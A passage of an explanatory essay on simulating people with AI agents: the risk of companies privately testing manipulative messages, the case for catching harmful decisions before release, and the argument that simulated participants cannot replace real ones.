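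None of these studies used Simile's agents, and some of those agents' known weaknesses limit the danger more than others. Exaggerated effects offer little protection, because a simulation that overstates every message's effect fivefold will still pick the most effective one if it ranks them correctly. Ranking similar messages is harder, as GPT-4's weaker results on megastudies suggest.

Tailoring messages to subgroups is even harder, because the Stanford agents appeared to show many false differences between subgroups. For now, a manipulator would probably gain more from using agents to find one message that works on nearly everyone than from writing a different one for each group.

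Advertisers have tested messages on the public for decades, and live tests provide better evidence than simulations. But in a live test, recipients can complain, journalists can notice and a platform can remove the advertisement. With agents, a company can test a dishonest message in private and discard it if it fails, so the public sees only the version that worked.

### Sparing people a bad decision

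The same privacy can protect people by letting a company find mistakes before they affect the public. In its launch statement, Simile argued that choices affecting millions are too often left to "intuition, experience, and luck". CVS's Srikant Narasimhan says on Simile's website that his teams can "fail safely in a controlled environment" instead of failing in front of customers. Park gave Sequoia Capital the example of a social media feed that spreads negative emotions. Today, a company may discover this only after releasing the feed to users.

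This argument is serious because the alternative to a simulation is often an experiment on people who don't know they are in one. Suppose a confusing new pharmacy notice would lead 2 percent of patients to stop taking a medicine. A live test on 10,000 patients would harm 200 of them, while a test on simulated agents would harm nobody. But if the simulation doesn't reveal the problem and the company skips the live test, sending the notice to a million patients would harm 20,000.

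Agents may be especially likely to miss this kind of problem. Smallville's agents were too agreeable, and the Columbia twins minded targeted advertising less than people did. A plan that agents react badly to is therefore worth reconsidering, but their approval is little reason to skip a small, carefully monitored test on people who have agreed to it.

### Simulating people instead of including them

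*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) objects to any replacement of human participants with language models. It reviews proposals to do this in research and product development, which often promised lower costs and more diverse data. The paper argues that such substitution conflicts with the values behind involving people, including representing their interests and giving them some influence over the result.

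A patient on an advisory panel can say that the company is asking the wrong question, demand a change or walk out. An AI agent modeled on that patient might generate the same complaint, but it has no interests of its own to defend, and the company can delete its answer without anyone knowing. The company may then claim to have listened to patients who never had a chance to speak. This problem concerns who has power over a decision, which is a separate question from whether a simulation can count as a poll.

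The agents may also sound like outsiders to the groups they represent. In a study of 16 demographic identities, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) found that models prompted to answer as members of a group often sounded more like outsiders imagining that group than like its members. Interviews should reduce this problem because they give the model a person's own words, but that person still has no say in questions that a client thinks of later.

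Companies make many decisions without consulting anyone, and in those cases agents could alert executives to concerns they would otherwise overlook. A company could also use agents to find the obvious problems before it meets with patients. The objection is strongest when the people affected are available and willing to talk, but the company questions their agents instead because that is cheaper. It applies especially to people with rare diseases or disabilities, because they are already expensive to reach and companies may stop trying once they have agents.
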